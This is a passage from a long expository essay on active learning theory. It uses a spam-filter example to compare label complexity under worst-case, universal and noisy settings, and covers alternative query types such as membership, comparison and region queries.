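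The proof that collecting takes many questions starts with any k messages from the pool. Because the messages are nearly at right angles, a rule with a random direction flags all k with probability of about pᵏ, as if each were flagged independently. A strategy that asks r questions can find k flagged messages in at most about (er/k)ᵏ ways, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the two shows that the strategy is unlikely to find k flagged messages unless r is at least about k/p. The argument holds for k up to about d/log m, which gives the bound.

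The theorem describes how the number of labels needed grows, but its bound is weak for problems of moderate size. In the proof, k is also inversely proportional to the fourth power of the boundary's distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. For p = 1%, that distance is 2.3. With 100 features and a million messages, k is then below one, ignoring constants, so the theorem doesn't improve on the older bound of 1/p. It starts to do so with thousands of features.

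Sharma's results confirm that the limit comes from the size of the pool. With unlimited unlabelled Gaussian data, about d log³d × log(d/ε) labels are enough for a fixed chance of failure, although the number of examples the method inspects is exponential in d. A learner that can create its own examples avoids the limit without inspecting so many.

### Finding the first example is a search

In all these problems, the gain depends on how many other cases one answer settles. If the rule is a cut-off, asking about the middle message settles about half the pool, but if any single message could be the exception, the same question settles only that message. The learner's skill at choosing makes no difference if the class of rules doesn't connect the cases to one another.

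Finding the first rare example is therefore a separate task from refining a boundary. Until the learner finds one, every label it receives is the same, so it has nothing to adapt to. Only information from outside the labels can shorten the search.

People often have such information. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses a hate-speech filter as its example. Random text sent for labelling may contain no hate speech, but a web search quickly turns up plenty. The paper models this search as a second kind of request, in which the learner submits its surviving rules and a person looks for an example that all of them get wrong.

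For bands, one such example restores the exponential gain. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that θ falls from the order of 1/ε to at most 4 once the learner knows one message inside the band. If the true rule flags k separate bands, the learner needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, and the number of labels again grows only with powers of log(1/ε). One example helps less with high-dimensional Gaussian data because it gives so little information about the next, so a learner confined to an ordinary pool would need many examples from outside it.

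### How typical the hard cases are

All these lower bounds describe worst cases, which a developer may never encounter. In Dasgupta's circle example, some rules are easy to learn and others are hard. When the line leaves a fair share of the messages on both sides, a few random labels are enough to find an example of each kind, and about log(1/ε) more are enough to locate the boundary. Only lines that cut off a tiny slice of the messages require 1/ε labels.

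The worst case also changes with the target accuracy ε, because the lower bound uses a band or slice just large enough to matter at that accuracy. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn that such bounds "should be interpreted carefully", because active learning can still beat passive learning in the limit when the rule and the data distribution stay fixed as ε shrinks. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) argues that most of the theory's worst-case bounds become vacuous as the dimension grows and so fail to capture typical high-dimensional problems.

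The objection is stronger against the circle, where both the data and the rule have to be unfavourable, than against the Gaussian result. The Gaussian data are as well behaved as theorists usually assume, and the proof draws the direction of the boundary at random, so the difficulty is typical of rules that flag a small fraction of high-dimensional data. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that rare classes also come up often in practice. If half of all mail is spam, a learner finds its first example after about two labels, but finding the first fraudulent payment takes about 100,000 labels if only one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent and nothing but a label distinguishes it. This holds however the learner chooses which payments to label.

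## Whether the gain appears in the long run

The worst-case bounds for bands and straight lines rely on a hard case that changes with the target. But a developer has one stream of mail and one true rule, and neither changes as the developer pays for more labels. Active learning might therefore do much better on each fixed problem than the worst-case bounds suggest.

### Choosing the constants after the distribution

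In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) worked out how passive learning behaves when the problem stays fixed. They point out that people usually test a method by training it on larger and larger samples from one source. Each source has its own curve of error against the number of labels, n, and worst-case theory describes only the upper envelope of these curves. Every curve can fall exponentially even if the envelope falls only as 1/n.

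A worst-case, or *uniform*, guarantee fixes the learner and its constants before considering any distribution. A *universal* guarantee also fixes the learner first, but it allows different constants for each distribution. In symbols, let n be the number of labels, ĥₙ the learned rule, P a distribution of correctly labelled messages and R(n) a rate such as 1/n. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two guarantees are

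uniform: ∃ learner ∃ C, c > 0 ∀ P ∀ n: E[error(ĥₙ)] ≤ C · R(cn)

universal: ∃ learner ∀ P ∃ C, c > 0 ∀ n: E[error(ĥₙ)] ≤ C · R(cn)

An error that falls as 1/n corresponds to a label complexity of 1/ε, and one that falls as e^(−n) to log(1/ε).

Bands show how much the swap matters. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, analyse the learner that searches at random for a flagged message and then bisects. For a band that covers a fraction w of messages, the search takes about 1/w labels and the bisection at most about 2 log₂(1/ε). A passive learner's error is about 1/n, twice its error for a single cut-off. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the approximate numbers of labels are:

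| Target error | Band of 10%, random labels | Band of 10%, chosen labels | Band of 0.1%, random labels | Band of 0.1%, chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 35 | 10,000 | 1,025 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 48 | 1,000,000 | 1,040 |

The zeros appear because a filter that flags nothing is already accurate enough. For the 10% band at a target error of 0.1%, the learner needs about ten labels to find the band and 18 to locate its edges. For the 0.1% band, it needs about 1,000 labels just to find the band.

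For any fixed band, the number of labels the search needs doesn't grow as the target error ε shrinks, so the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. The uniform guarantee also has to cover bands whose width w shrinks along with ε, so the search's 1/w term becomes 1/ε.

The band's width, w, also determines how fast the exponential falls. The chance of missing the band in k random labels is about e^(−wk), so c is roughly proportional to w. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, analyses a version that uses half its labels for the search, and shows that (2/w) ln(1/ε) labels reduce the average error to 2ε. For the 0.1% band and an average error of 0.01%, this guarantee requires about 20,000 labels, twice what passive learning needs. For an error of one in a million, it requires about 29,000, while passive learning needs a million.

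### Finding a good rule without knowing that it is good

Suppose the true filter flags nothing. The learner never finds a flagged message, so it returns the filter that flags nothing. That filter was correct from the start, but the learner can't be sure of it. To be 95% confident that no flagged band covers more than 0.1% of messages, it needs about 3,000 random labels, all of them "not spam".

Balcan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of label complexity. The *verifiable* kind counts the labels a learner needs to produce a rule with error at most ε and prove that the error is that low. The *true* kind counts the labels needed to produce such a rule, whether or not anyone can confirm its error. The two usually differ by at most a constant factor in passive learning, but the gap can be exponential in active learning. They argue that researchers had underrated active learning because they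 had been including the labels needed for verification.

For single bands, only the filter that flags nothing causes this problem. Once the learner has found one flagged message, its error can be no larger than the remaining gaps around the band's two edges. The problem is common in richer classes. If the class allows up to five bands and the true filter has three, the learner can never rule out a tiny fourth band.

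Balcan and colleagues show that, when no proof is required, for any class of finite VC dimension, any fixed distribution and any passive method, some active method has a label complexity that grows strictly more slowly as ε shrinks. This holds for every true rule except those that the passive method already learns with a bounded number of labels. Active learning therefore needs o(1/ε) labels, meaning that the number of labels divided by 1/ε tends to zero. The gain is exponential for filters with several bands, for decision trees on evenly spread data, and for linear rules with off-centre boundaries when the data lie evenly on a sphere.

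The proofs of the exponential gains divide a class into a sequence of easier subclasses and run a separate learner on each. The learner for the i-th subclass gets about 1/(4i²) of the labels, and a final round compares the resulting rules on examples where they disagree. If the true rule is in the tenth subclass, the method may need 400 times as many labels as a learner run on that subclass alone. This factor stays the same as ε shrinks, so it doesn't affect the rate.

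Some fixed problems stay hard at every level of accuracy. Balcan and colleagues construct one from an infinite tree in which each rule marks a single path downwards. After finding the marked node at one level, the learner has to search among that node's children for the next, as in the search for one phishing message among many, and the number of children grows with each level. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, yet its label complexity can be made as close to 1/ε as desired by the choice of tree.

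Balcan and colleagues consider such problems contrived. Friedman's *Active Learning for Smooth Problems* supports this view with a theorem. The theorem assumes that a rule's boundary moves smoothly as its m parameters change, and that the data have a continuous, positive density over a bounded region. Under these and a few other mild conditions, the disagreement coefficient near the true rule is at most 2m^(3/2), which makes the gain exponential. For 100 parameters, the bound is 2,000. If constants are ignored, this bound guarantees a saving only at target errors below about one in 30,000. The theorem also doesn't cover raw word counts, because they take only whole-number values.

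### Turning a passive learner into an active one

The method that Balcan and colleagues used for their general result works only if the distribution of unlabelled data is known. Hanneke removed this requirement with a procedure that gives any passive learner more labelled examples than the number of labels the procedure is allowed to request.

The procedure spends a third of its budget on random labels. For each new message, it then either requests the label or infers it. CAL would request nearly every label if the true filter flagged nothing, because almost any new message could lie in a tiny band of its own.

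Hanneke avoids this problem by picking a second message at random as a probe and dividing the surviving rules into those that flag the probe and those that don't. If both groups contain rules arbitrarily close to the true one, any label that every rule in one group gives to a message must be correct, apart from exceptions of probability zero. Suppose the rules are bands, and a message already marked "not spam" lies between the probe and the new message. No surviving band can cover both, so every rule that flags the probe labels the new message "not spam", and the procedure records that label without requesting it.

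The active learner takes a vote of many probes on each message. Richer classes may need probes in pairs or larger sets, but never more than d at a time, where d is the VC dimension. The passive learner trains on each of the d + 1 resulting samples, and the active learner uses the last third of the budget to choose among the trained rules. Hanneke proves that, for every class of finite VC dimension, this method improves on every passive learner in the long run, except on problems where the passive learner already needs very few labels.

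The labels the procedure infers are reliable only once the initial random sample is large enough, and the required size depends on the true rule. If the true band covers 0.1% of messages and the initial sample contains 300, the sample misses the band 74% of the time. When it does, the probes vote to record messages inside the band as "not spam". The final comparison catches the mistake only if one of the other trained rules has found the band. Hanneke therefore recommends using this kind of label complexity to design algorithms, not to predict how many labels an application will need.

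### The four possible rates

In *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues completely classified the possible rates of active learning when labels are correct. They allow the learner any number of unlabelled examples, as long as it fixes the number before it starts. Every class then has one of four universal rates, while Bousquet and colleagues found three for passive learning.

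| Example class | Error after n random labels | Error after n chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on whole-number scores | e^(−n) | as fast as desired |
| Bands on a continuous score | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Linear rules in two or more dimensions | 1/n | faster than 1/n, but possibly only slightly |
| All possible rules | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

Three kinds of infinite tree separate the classes. A *Littlestone tree* is a branching series of questions about single messages, in which every possible run of answers fits some rule. Cut-offs on a continuous score have an infinite Littlestone tree, because another question always fits between two scores. If the scores are whole numbers, only 1,000 cut-offs remain after a "not spam" at 0 and a "spam" at 1,000, so the questions must end. An active learner can then identify the cut-off exactly, while a passive learner has to wait for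 the right messages to turn up.

In a *star tree*, each step presents a group of labelled messages, with one more message than the step before, and changes the label of exactly one. This amounts to an endless series of searches for one exception in a growing group. Bands have no infinite star tree, because only two edges remain to be found after the first flagged message. Straight lines do have one, because a line that has separated one message from its neighbours can still tilt slightly, and a larger group of messages on a short, nearly flat arc along the line poses the same problem again.

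A *VCL tree* (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) also has growing groups, but it allows every possible combination of labels within each group, so knowing some of a group's labels gives no information about the rest. If a class has an infinite VCL tree, which is possible only when its VC dimension is infinite, active learning guarantees no better rate than passive learning.

Linear rules, probably the most familiar class in the table, have a weak guarantee. For any rate that improves on 1/n, such as 1/(n ln ln n), and any learner, there is a distribution on which the learner's error is at least that large, up to constants, at infinitely many values of n. At a million labels, 1/(n ln ln n) is smaller than 1/n by a factor of only about 2.6.

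Hanneke and colleagues prove this with distributions that concentrate all the data on the points of a star tree. By contrast, Sharma shows that for linear rules, the logarithmic label count for Gaussian data holds with the same constants for every distribution that reaches every region of space and gives no flat boundary positive probability. But the number of unlabelled examples depends on the distribution, and if the learner fixes that number in advance, it again needs about 1/ε labels for at least one distribution in three or more dimensions.

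The table also assumes that every label is correct. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) finds a different set of passive rates without that assumption, including o(1/√n) for many classes that reach 1/n with correct labels.

### Long-run rates and deadlines

These theorems give some support to Gwern's expectation that learners with more choices do better in the limit. But a contest between developers ends after a finite number of labels, and the advantage may not have appeared by then.

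"Rates alone say nothing about the constants," write Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*. They study passive learning, and one remedy they use is to split the error bound into

K · R(n) + δ(n),

where K is the same for every distribution and δ(n) shrinks faster than R(n). The distribution then affects only how long it takes for the rate R(n) to take over. Devale and colleagues also study guarantees whose constants may depend on the unlabelled data but not on the labels. A company with an archive of mail could use such a guarantee, because it can examine the archive before anyone labels anything.

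The archive doesn't help with bands, though, because evenly spread scores look the same whether the true band covers 10% of messages, 0.1% or none. A guarantee that holds in all these cases again needs about 1/ε labels, as Hanneke notes.

Outside knowledge can make the long-run result usable. A developer who knows that at least 5% of mail falls in the band can expect to find it within about 20 labels. For linear rules on evenly spread spherical data, Balcan and colleagues show that the disagreement coefficient is at most a constant times √d/λ, where λ is the share of messages in the rarer class. A developer who knows a minimum for λ can therefore calculate a guarantee in advance.

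Without such knowledge, early results can mislead. If the true band covers 0.1% of messages, an active learner has a 61% chance of missing it in the first 500 labels, the same as a passive learner. A developer who compared the two methods at that point would usually see no difference. But once the active learner finds its first flagged message, about 40 more labels reduce its error from one in a thousand to one in a million.

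## What errors in the labels do to the gain

Users sometimes press the wrong button, and they disagree about some messages. A single wrong answer early in a bisection can ruin the filter, as the example with a true cut-off of 0.9 showed. The obvious fix is to ask each question several times and accept the majority answer.

### What repetition costs

Suppose the learner has nine questions to ask, as it did with the pool of 500 messages, and all nine majorities must be right with 95% probability. Each majority can then have at most about a 0.56% chance of being wrong.

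| Share of wrong answers | Answers per question | Total for nine questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 7 | 63 |
| 40% | about 155 | about 1,400 |
| 49% | about 16,000 | about 145,000 |

If the share of wrong answers is 1/2 − γ, the number of repetitions grows as 1/γ². It hardly depends on the target error ε, so for a fixed γ the total number of labels still grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε). Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, confirm that this holds beyond cut-offs. Active learning needs essentially as many labels as it does without noise if the class contains the best possible rule and every label's probability of being wrong is at least a fixed margin below one half. This noise condition is called bounded noise, or Massart noise.

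Repeating a question helps correct label errors only if the mistakes are independent. A user who misreads a message once will probably misread it again, so the learner has to ask different users, or ask about several messages with nearly the same score.

Another repair is to stop discarding rules after a single contradicting label. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner requests each label with a probability that depends on how far the surviving rules' predictions differ. A label requested with probability 1/4 counts four times, to make up for similar messages the learner skipped. The learner drops a rule only when the rule's weighted error exceeds the lowest weighted error by more than a certain margin.

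This method almost always keeps the best rule, whatever the noise, and never needs many more labels than passive learning. But it is slow to eliminate the others. With 1,000 rules and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is still about 17 percentage points after 10,000 messages.

### A limit that no choice of labels can beat

The table also shows when repeating a question becomes impractical. If users are almost evenly split on a message, the learner needs an enormous number of answers to find out which way they lean. In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen turned this into a lower bound for all active learning. Suppose all mail consists of copies of one newsletter, and a random user marks it as spam with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to find out which, and choosing its questions doesn't help because every message is the same.

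The same idea gives a bound that depends on the best-in-class error ν and the VC dimension d. Suppose a fraction 2ν of mail is ambiguous and users agree about the rest. The ambiguous mail comes in d equally common kinds, such as newsletters and receipts, and the class contains a rule for every way of labelling them. For each kind, a user picks the more common label with probability 1/2 + γ.

The best rule predicts the majority label for every kind and is still wrong about nearly half of the ambiguous mail, so its error is about ν. A learner that predicts the minority label for a fraction q of the kinds adds 4νγq to that error. If γ = ε/ν, the added error is 4εq, so the learner misses the target if it gets more than a quarter of the kinds wrong.

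Each kind takes about 1/γ² = ν²/ε² answers to settle, and answers about newsletters reveal nothing about receipts. The learner therefore needs on the order of

dν²/ε²

labels. Better choices can't reduce this number, because it already assumes that the learner never wastes a question on unambiguous mail.

A passive learner has to work out how to label the same kinds of ambiguous mail, but only a fraction 2ν of its labels fall on such mail. It therefore needs about 1/(2ν) times as many labels as the active learner, which again gives the passive requirement of dν/ε², up to a constant factor.

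Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a general lower bound that strengthened Kääriäinen's. They also express the limit as a share of the messages a learner sees, which is about νT labels for T messages. Passive learning needs T = dν/ε² messages, and for that number the limit is again dν²/ε² labels.

### Every class gains, but by a limited factor

For many years, researchers could not show that active learning reaches this limit in general. Their guarantees contained an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient θ, that could cancel the saving. For linear rules through the origin with 100 weights and evenly spread data, the bound on θ was about 31. The guarantees multiplied the passive requirement by θν, which is about 1.6 with this bound and ν = 5%, so they showed no gain in this case.

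*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the extra factor from the leading term for every class of rules. The leading term is the part of the label count that dominates when ε is small compared with ν. It is now smaller than the passive requirement by a factor proportional to ν, so it matches the limit of dν²/ε².

This applies even to bands and straight lines, for which active learning offers no worst-case gain when the labels are correct. The reason is that passive learning needs many more labels when there is noise, and an active learner can avoid part of that increase by concentrating on the ambiguous cases.

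Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the idea behind the algorithm as isolating regions by how variable their labels are. Their version for passive learning gradually discards rules with higher error. As it does so, it looks for two remaining rules that have nearly equal error but disagree about many messages, and it sets those messages aside to learn separately.

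A rough count shows why this helps. Two rules that each have an error of about ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of the messages, because one of them is wrong wherever they differ. If the learner sets aside about that much mail, it can use most of its labels there. It then needs an accuracy of only about ε/(2ν) on that mail. Even if the labels there are close to coin flips, the passive formula gives a total on the order of dν²/ε² labels.

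For any fixed ν, the gain approaches a constant factor of about 1/ν as the target gets stricter, so the exponential gain that Gwern cites disappears. At ν = 5%, the factor is about twenty. Active and passive learners then both need a hundred times as many labels for a target ten times stricter.

The lower-order terms can reduce the factor of 1/ν considerably. A guarantee for every problem with best-in-class error up to ν also has to cover problems with no noise at all. For linear rules in many dimensions, this adds about d/ε labels to both the active and the passive leading term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that gives

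gain ≈ (ν + ε)/(ν² + ε).

| ν | ε | Passive, leading term | Active, leading term | Noiseless part, d/ε | Gain from leading terms | Gain with noiseless part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,000d | 100d | 100d | 10 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 1% | 500d | 25d | 100d | 20 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50,000d | 2,500d | 1,000d | 20 | 15 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000d | 100d | 1,000d | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000d | 10,000d | 10,000d | 100 | 50 |

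In the fourth row, the leading terms alone would give a hundredfold gain, but the actual gain is only tenfold because the noiseless part is ten times as large as the active leading term. The gain reaches half of 1/ν only when ε falls to about ν², which is a target of one in 10,000 when ν = 1%. For cut-offs, the noiseless part grows only with log(1/ε), so the gain comes close to 1/ν at a much larger ε.

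The formulas also imply that active learning benefits more from richer models than passive learning does. If a developer switches to a class with twice the VC dimension and half the best-in-class error, the passive leading term stays the same, while the active one falls by half. A richer class lowers the error only if the old rules were too simple. No class of rules can remove errors that come from users disagreeing with one another.

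### Correct labels but no perfect rule

The limit also applies when every label is correct, as long as no rule in the class is perfect. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy credit this observation to Kääriäinen as well. Suppose two filters disagree about a huge variety of messages, and each is right about roughly half of them. Detecting a difference of ε between their error rates takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, because of the same random fluctuation that slows passive learning.

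If the two filters differ on only 50 distinct messages, the learner can ask for the labels of all 50. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) suggests on similar grounds that active learning may have a significant advantage when the same input always gets the same label, and leaves the general case to future work.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy determine which classes still allow an exponential gain when noise is bounded but the best possible rule may lie outside the class. The star number and the largest number of points on which any two rules in the class differ must both be finite. Both are infinite in many natural cases, including linear rules on continuous data.

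They also found that letting the finished filter abstain avoids the limit. Each abstention counts as slightly fewer errors than a random guess makes on average, for instance 0.49 instead of 0.5. On Kääriäinen's newsletter, the learner can then abstain without requesting any labels. In practice, a person could classify the messages the filter abstains on. For a class with a bounded disagreement coefficient, the number of labels again grows only as log²(1/ε), whatever the noise.

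However, the constants are large. If the penalty for abstaining is 1/2 − p, the bound contains a factor of 1/p², which is 10,000 when the penalty is 0.49. For the cut-off filter at a target of 0.1%, the bound is about four million labels, leaving out other constants. A passive learner needs roughly one million without abstaining.

At a target of one in a million, the active bound is about nine million labels, compared with a trillion for passive learning. But a passive learner that can also abstain needs about 1.4 billion. Much of the improvement therefore comes from abstaining rather than from choosing which examples to label.

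### Between clean labels and coin flips

Bounded noise rules out near-ties completely, and the worst-case bound allows as many as ν permits. In many applications, a few messages are close to a tie and most are not. The usual model of this situation is Tsybakov noise, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov. Let η(x) be the probability that a user marks message x as spam. The class must contain the best possible rule, and for some constant C and some α between 0 and 1,

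P( |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

At α = 1/2, the exponent is 1, so halving the distance t from an even split also halves the permitted share of messages. As α approaches 1, near-ties become so rare that the model approaches bounded noise, while as α approaches 0, the condition stops restricting the noise.

A short calculation shows how the number of labels depends on α. The messages within t of an even split make up about t^(α/(1−α)) of all mail. Getting them wrong adds about t times that share to the error, or t^(1/(1−α)), which reaches ε when t is about ε^(1−α). An active learner can settle these messages with about 1/t² answers per degree of freedom, so its total is about

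d/ε^(2−2α).

Only a fraction ε^α of a passive learner's labels fall on these messages, so it needs about

d/ε^(2−α).

Hanneke, Wang and Xu proved in August 2026 that the passive rate is exactly this, with log(1/δ) added to d. The best earlier upper bound had an extra logarithmic factor, and whether that factor was necessary had been an open question for about twenty years. The new guarantee applies only to unrealistically large samples. At α = 1/2, the sample has to exceed d + log(1/δ) by a factor on the order of 12²⁴, or about 10²⁶.

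The active rate also has to respect the noiseless limit. Hanneke and Yang found that when noise is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels. When it is low, the star number matters again. The division falls at α = 1/2, where 1/ε^(2−2α) equals the 1/ε that classes with an infinite star number need without noise. At a target error of 0.1%, the formulas give the following numbers of labels per unit of d, without constants and logarithms:

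| α | Passive | Active, small star number | Active, infinite star number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 178,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 5,600 | 32 | 1,000 |

Active learning has an advantage in every row, and Hanneke and Yang proved that this is always true under Tsybakov noise when α is strictly between 0 and 1. Unlike the factor 1/ν, this gain keeps growing as the target error ε shrinks, but it grows as a power of 1/ε instead of exponentially. For classes with an infinite star number, the gain is largest at intermediate noise, because at low noise the learner must still search for rare examples, and at high noise too many examples are almost equally likely to have either label.

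Hanneke and Yang's method requests labels for the same message repeatedly, but it also estimates how much the answers vary and stops when they are nearly evenly split. Repeating every question until the answer was clear would use most of the labels on near-ties, where a wrong decision adds hardly any error.

### When an exact tie removes the gain

These results are sensitive to details that make no difference to passive learning. Zhu gives the example of exact ties. If users split evenly on a message, either label is equally good, so the filter can't make a mistake, but a learner that keeps asking until it knows which way users lean will never stop.

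Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, showed how much this can matter. They studied rules of no fixed form and assumed only that η changes smoothly from one message to the next. One version of Tsybakov's condition limits all messages within t of an even split, as the formula above does. The other limits only those that are close to even but not exactly even:

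P( 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C · t^(α/(1−α)).

Passive learning has the same rate under both versions. Under the second, when the data are spread nearly evenly, no active learner can improve on that rate. Users may now be exactly tied on a large share of the mail, except in small patches where they lean slightly one way. The learner can't tell these patches from the tied mail around them without testing, so it has to spread its labels over the whole region, as a passive learner does.

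The result does not rule out gains for more structured classes. Zhu gives an algorithm that tolerates such points and keeps guarantees similar to those under ordinary Tsybakov noise.

Hanneke and Yang found another such difference. Tsybakov noise implies the Bernstein condition, under which any rule with nearly the lowest error must agree with the best rule on nearly all messages. Passive learning needs the same number of labels under either condition, apart from a logarithmic factor, but active learning can need significantly more under the Bernstein condition. So a developer can't work out how much choosing which messages to label would help just from how fast a passive learner improves on a data set.

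### Estimating quantities instead of categories

Many learning problems involve estimating a number, such as the temperature at each point of a field, from measurements that usually contain random errors. *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (Castro, Willett and Nowak, 2005) compared choosing where to measure with fixing the locations in advance.

If the only assumption is that the quantity varies smoothly everywhere, choosing measurements adaptively does not improve the rate at which error falls. Each measurement gives information only about its surroundings, and in the worst case every part of the field is equally hard to estimate. Spreading the measurements evenly is therefore as good as any adaptive plan, up to a constant factor.

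The result changes if the quantity is constant except for a jump along a sharp boundary, like the edge of an oil spill. With n measurements spread evenly over a plane, neighbouring points are about 1/√n apart, so the learner can locate the edge only to within about that distance, and the average squared error is also about 1/√n. An active learner can make a rough map first and take the rest of its measurements near the edge, which can reduce the error to about 1/n. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 1% takes 10,000 evenly spread measurements or 100 chosen ones.

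In k dimensions, the passive error after n measurements falls as n^(−1/k) and the active error at best as n^(−1/(k−1)). In three dimensions, reaching 1% error takes about a million measurements with passive learning and, at best, about 10,000 with active learning. In a hundred dimensions, the two exponents are almost equal and both methods are too slow to be practical, because the boundary extends in 99 of the 100 dimensions.

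### An early test on real data

In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018), Stephen Mussmann and Percy Liang examined whether the final error predicts the gain in practice. They used logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, and uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples on which the current model's predictions are least certain. They defined data efficiency as the number of labels needed to reach a given error with randomly chosen examples, divided by the number needed with uncertainty sampling.

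On 21 public data sets, data efficiency had a strong inverse correlation with the error of the final classifier. For a variant of the method, data efficiency in the long run is provably within a constant factor of the inverse of that error. This agrees with the factor of 1/ν, although the proof takes a different route and applies to a much simpler algorithm than Hanneke's. If this pattern holds, the gain is on the order of four when the final model errs 25% of the time, and on the order of a hundred when it errs 1% of the time.

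## Asking about cases that are not in the data

A learner that picks from a pool can ask only for the label of one existing message at a time, which causes many of its failures. Other kinds of questions can restore the exponential gain when no choice of existing messages would help.

### A line that isolates one message

Suppose again that 1,000 messages lie on a circle and a straight line cuts off a single phishing message. A learner that can ask only about messages in the pool needs about 500 questions on average, but one that can make membership queries can ask about a made-up message anywhere in the plane.

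The learner draws a square around the circle and asks about the four corners. Wherever the line runs, one or two of the corners are phishing. The line therefore crosses two edges of the square, and the learner finds each crossing point by bisection. These two points determine the line, so the learner can identify the phishing message with about 30 questions in total. The method works because a line that cuts off only one message on the circle still cuts off half of the plane.

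Wang and Dughmi prove that membership queries give an exponential gain for straight lines however the messages are distributed in the plane. Their method picks a centre point so that every line through it has at least a third of the unsettled messages on each side. It then queries at most seven made-up points: the corners of a surrounding square, the centre and the midpoints of two edges. A straight line can't separate a point from others that surround it, so if three corners share a label, everything in the triangle between them has that label. The triangle is half the square, cut through the centre, so it contains at least a third of the unsettled messages.

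In the worst case, the seven answers settle a twelfth of the remaining messages. At that rate, a million messages take at most about 1,100 questions. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) had already proved an exponential gain for any number of features. Its learner needs about d log²d × log(d/(εδ)) questions for any distribution, while the theoretical minimum is about d log(1/ε).

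Bands of suspicion scores remain hard to learn, because a made-up message, like a real one, tests only one point on the scale. The star number is infinite for both bands and straight lines, so it no longer determines which classes gain.

Membership queries also don't remove the need for real data. Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner with no sample of real data might ask only about cases that never occur. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that membership queries can't reduce the number of random examples a learner needs. The queries can only reduce how many of those examples need labels.

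### A conjecture about which classes gain

Nobody has yet found a number that characterizes how many membership queries a learner needs, as the star number does for label requests from a pool. Wang and Dughmi first tried the number of questions needed to confirm an already known labelling. This fails because they can construct a class in which two questions always confirm the labelling but finding it takes on the order of 1/ε questions.

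They conjecture instead that a class with infinitely many rules gains exponentially only if some fixed number of questions, chosen in advance, can always halve the number of labellings still possible for the pool. The converse holds because repeated halving soon leaves one labelling. They can prove the conjecture only for classes in which learning is almost as fast as possible. If log₂ m + B questions always suffice for a pool of m messages, then 2^(B+2) − 1 questions are enough to halve the possibilities.

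The difficulty is that a learner might make slow progress at first and fast progress later. Suppose someone has hidden a document in one of 20 filing cabinets, each with about a million numbered folders. The learner can ask whether the document is in a particular cabinet. Once it knows the cabinet, it can ask for each of the 20 binary digits of the folder's number. Forty questions are enough to search all 21 million folders, but the learner needs about ten to rule out the first half, and would need more if there were more cabinets. Wang and Dughmi show that finite classes can behave this way, but they don't know whether an infinite class can.

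### Comparisons and questions about groups

A *comparison query* asks which of two examples fits a given label more strongly. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of asking a person which of two films they preferred, as well as whether they liked each one. Similarly, a user could say which of two messages looks more like spam.

For messages with two features, Kane and colleagues use rounds of at most 60 questions. The learner requests labels for 30 random messages and then uses comparisons to find q, the spam message among them closest to the boundary. Moving from q towards any other known spam message leads further into the spam side, so any message the learner can reach from q by combining two such moves must be spam. The same reasoning applies to legitimate messages. With probability at least one half, a round determines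 the labels of half of the remaining messages, so the number of questions grows only with log n.

With three or more features, comparisons can become useless. Kane and colleagues arrange n messages so that every candidate rule ranks them in the same order, so the learner has to search for the exception one label at a time. Comparisons help again if the features take few values. For example, a filter that records only whether each of 100 words is present can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible messages. A learner that can only request labels may have to ask about every one, but if it can also request comparisons, about 10,000 questions are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kane and colleagues leave open whether a computer could choose those questions efficiently.

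A *region query* asks whether every example in some region has a given label, for instance whether all messages with more than ten links are spam. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, show how such questions work when each message is a point in the plane. The learner draws two lines that divide the messages into four groups of about equal size. The true boundary is a straight line, so it can pass through at most three of the groups, and the messages in at least one group all have the same label. The learner can find that group with at most eight questions, which labels about a quarter of the messages. Repeating this on the remaining messages, the learner can label a million messages with about 400 questions.

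Region queries also work for bands, because the learner can ask whether every message that scores below 0.5 is legitimate. For any class of VC dimension d, Kontonis and colleagues' method labels n messages with only about d log n region queries.

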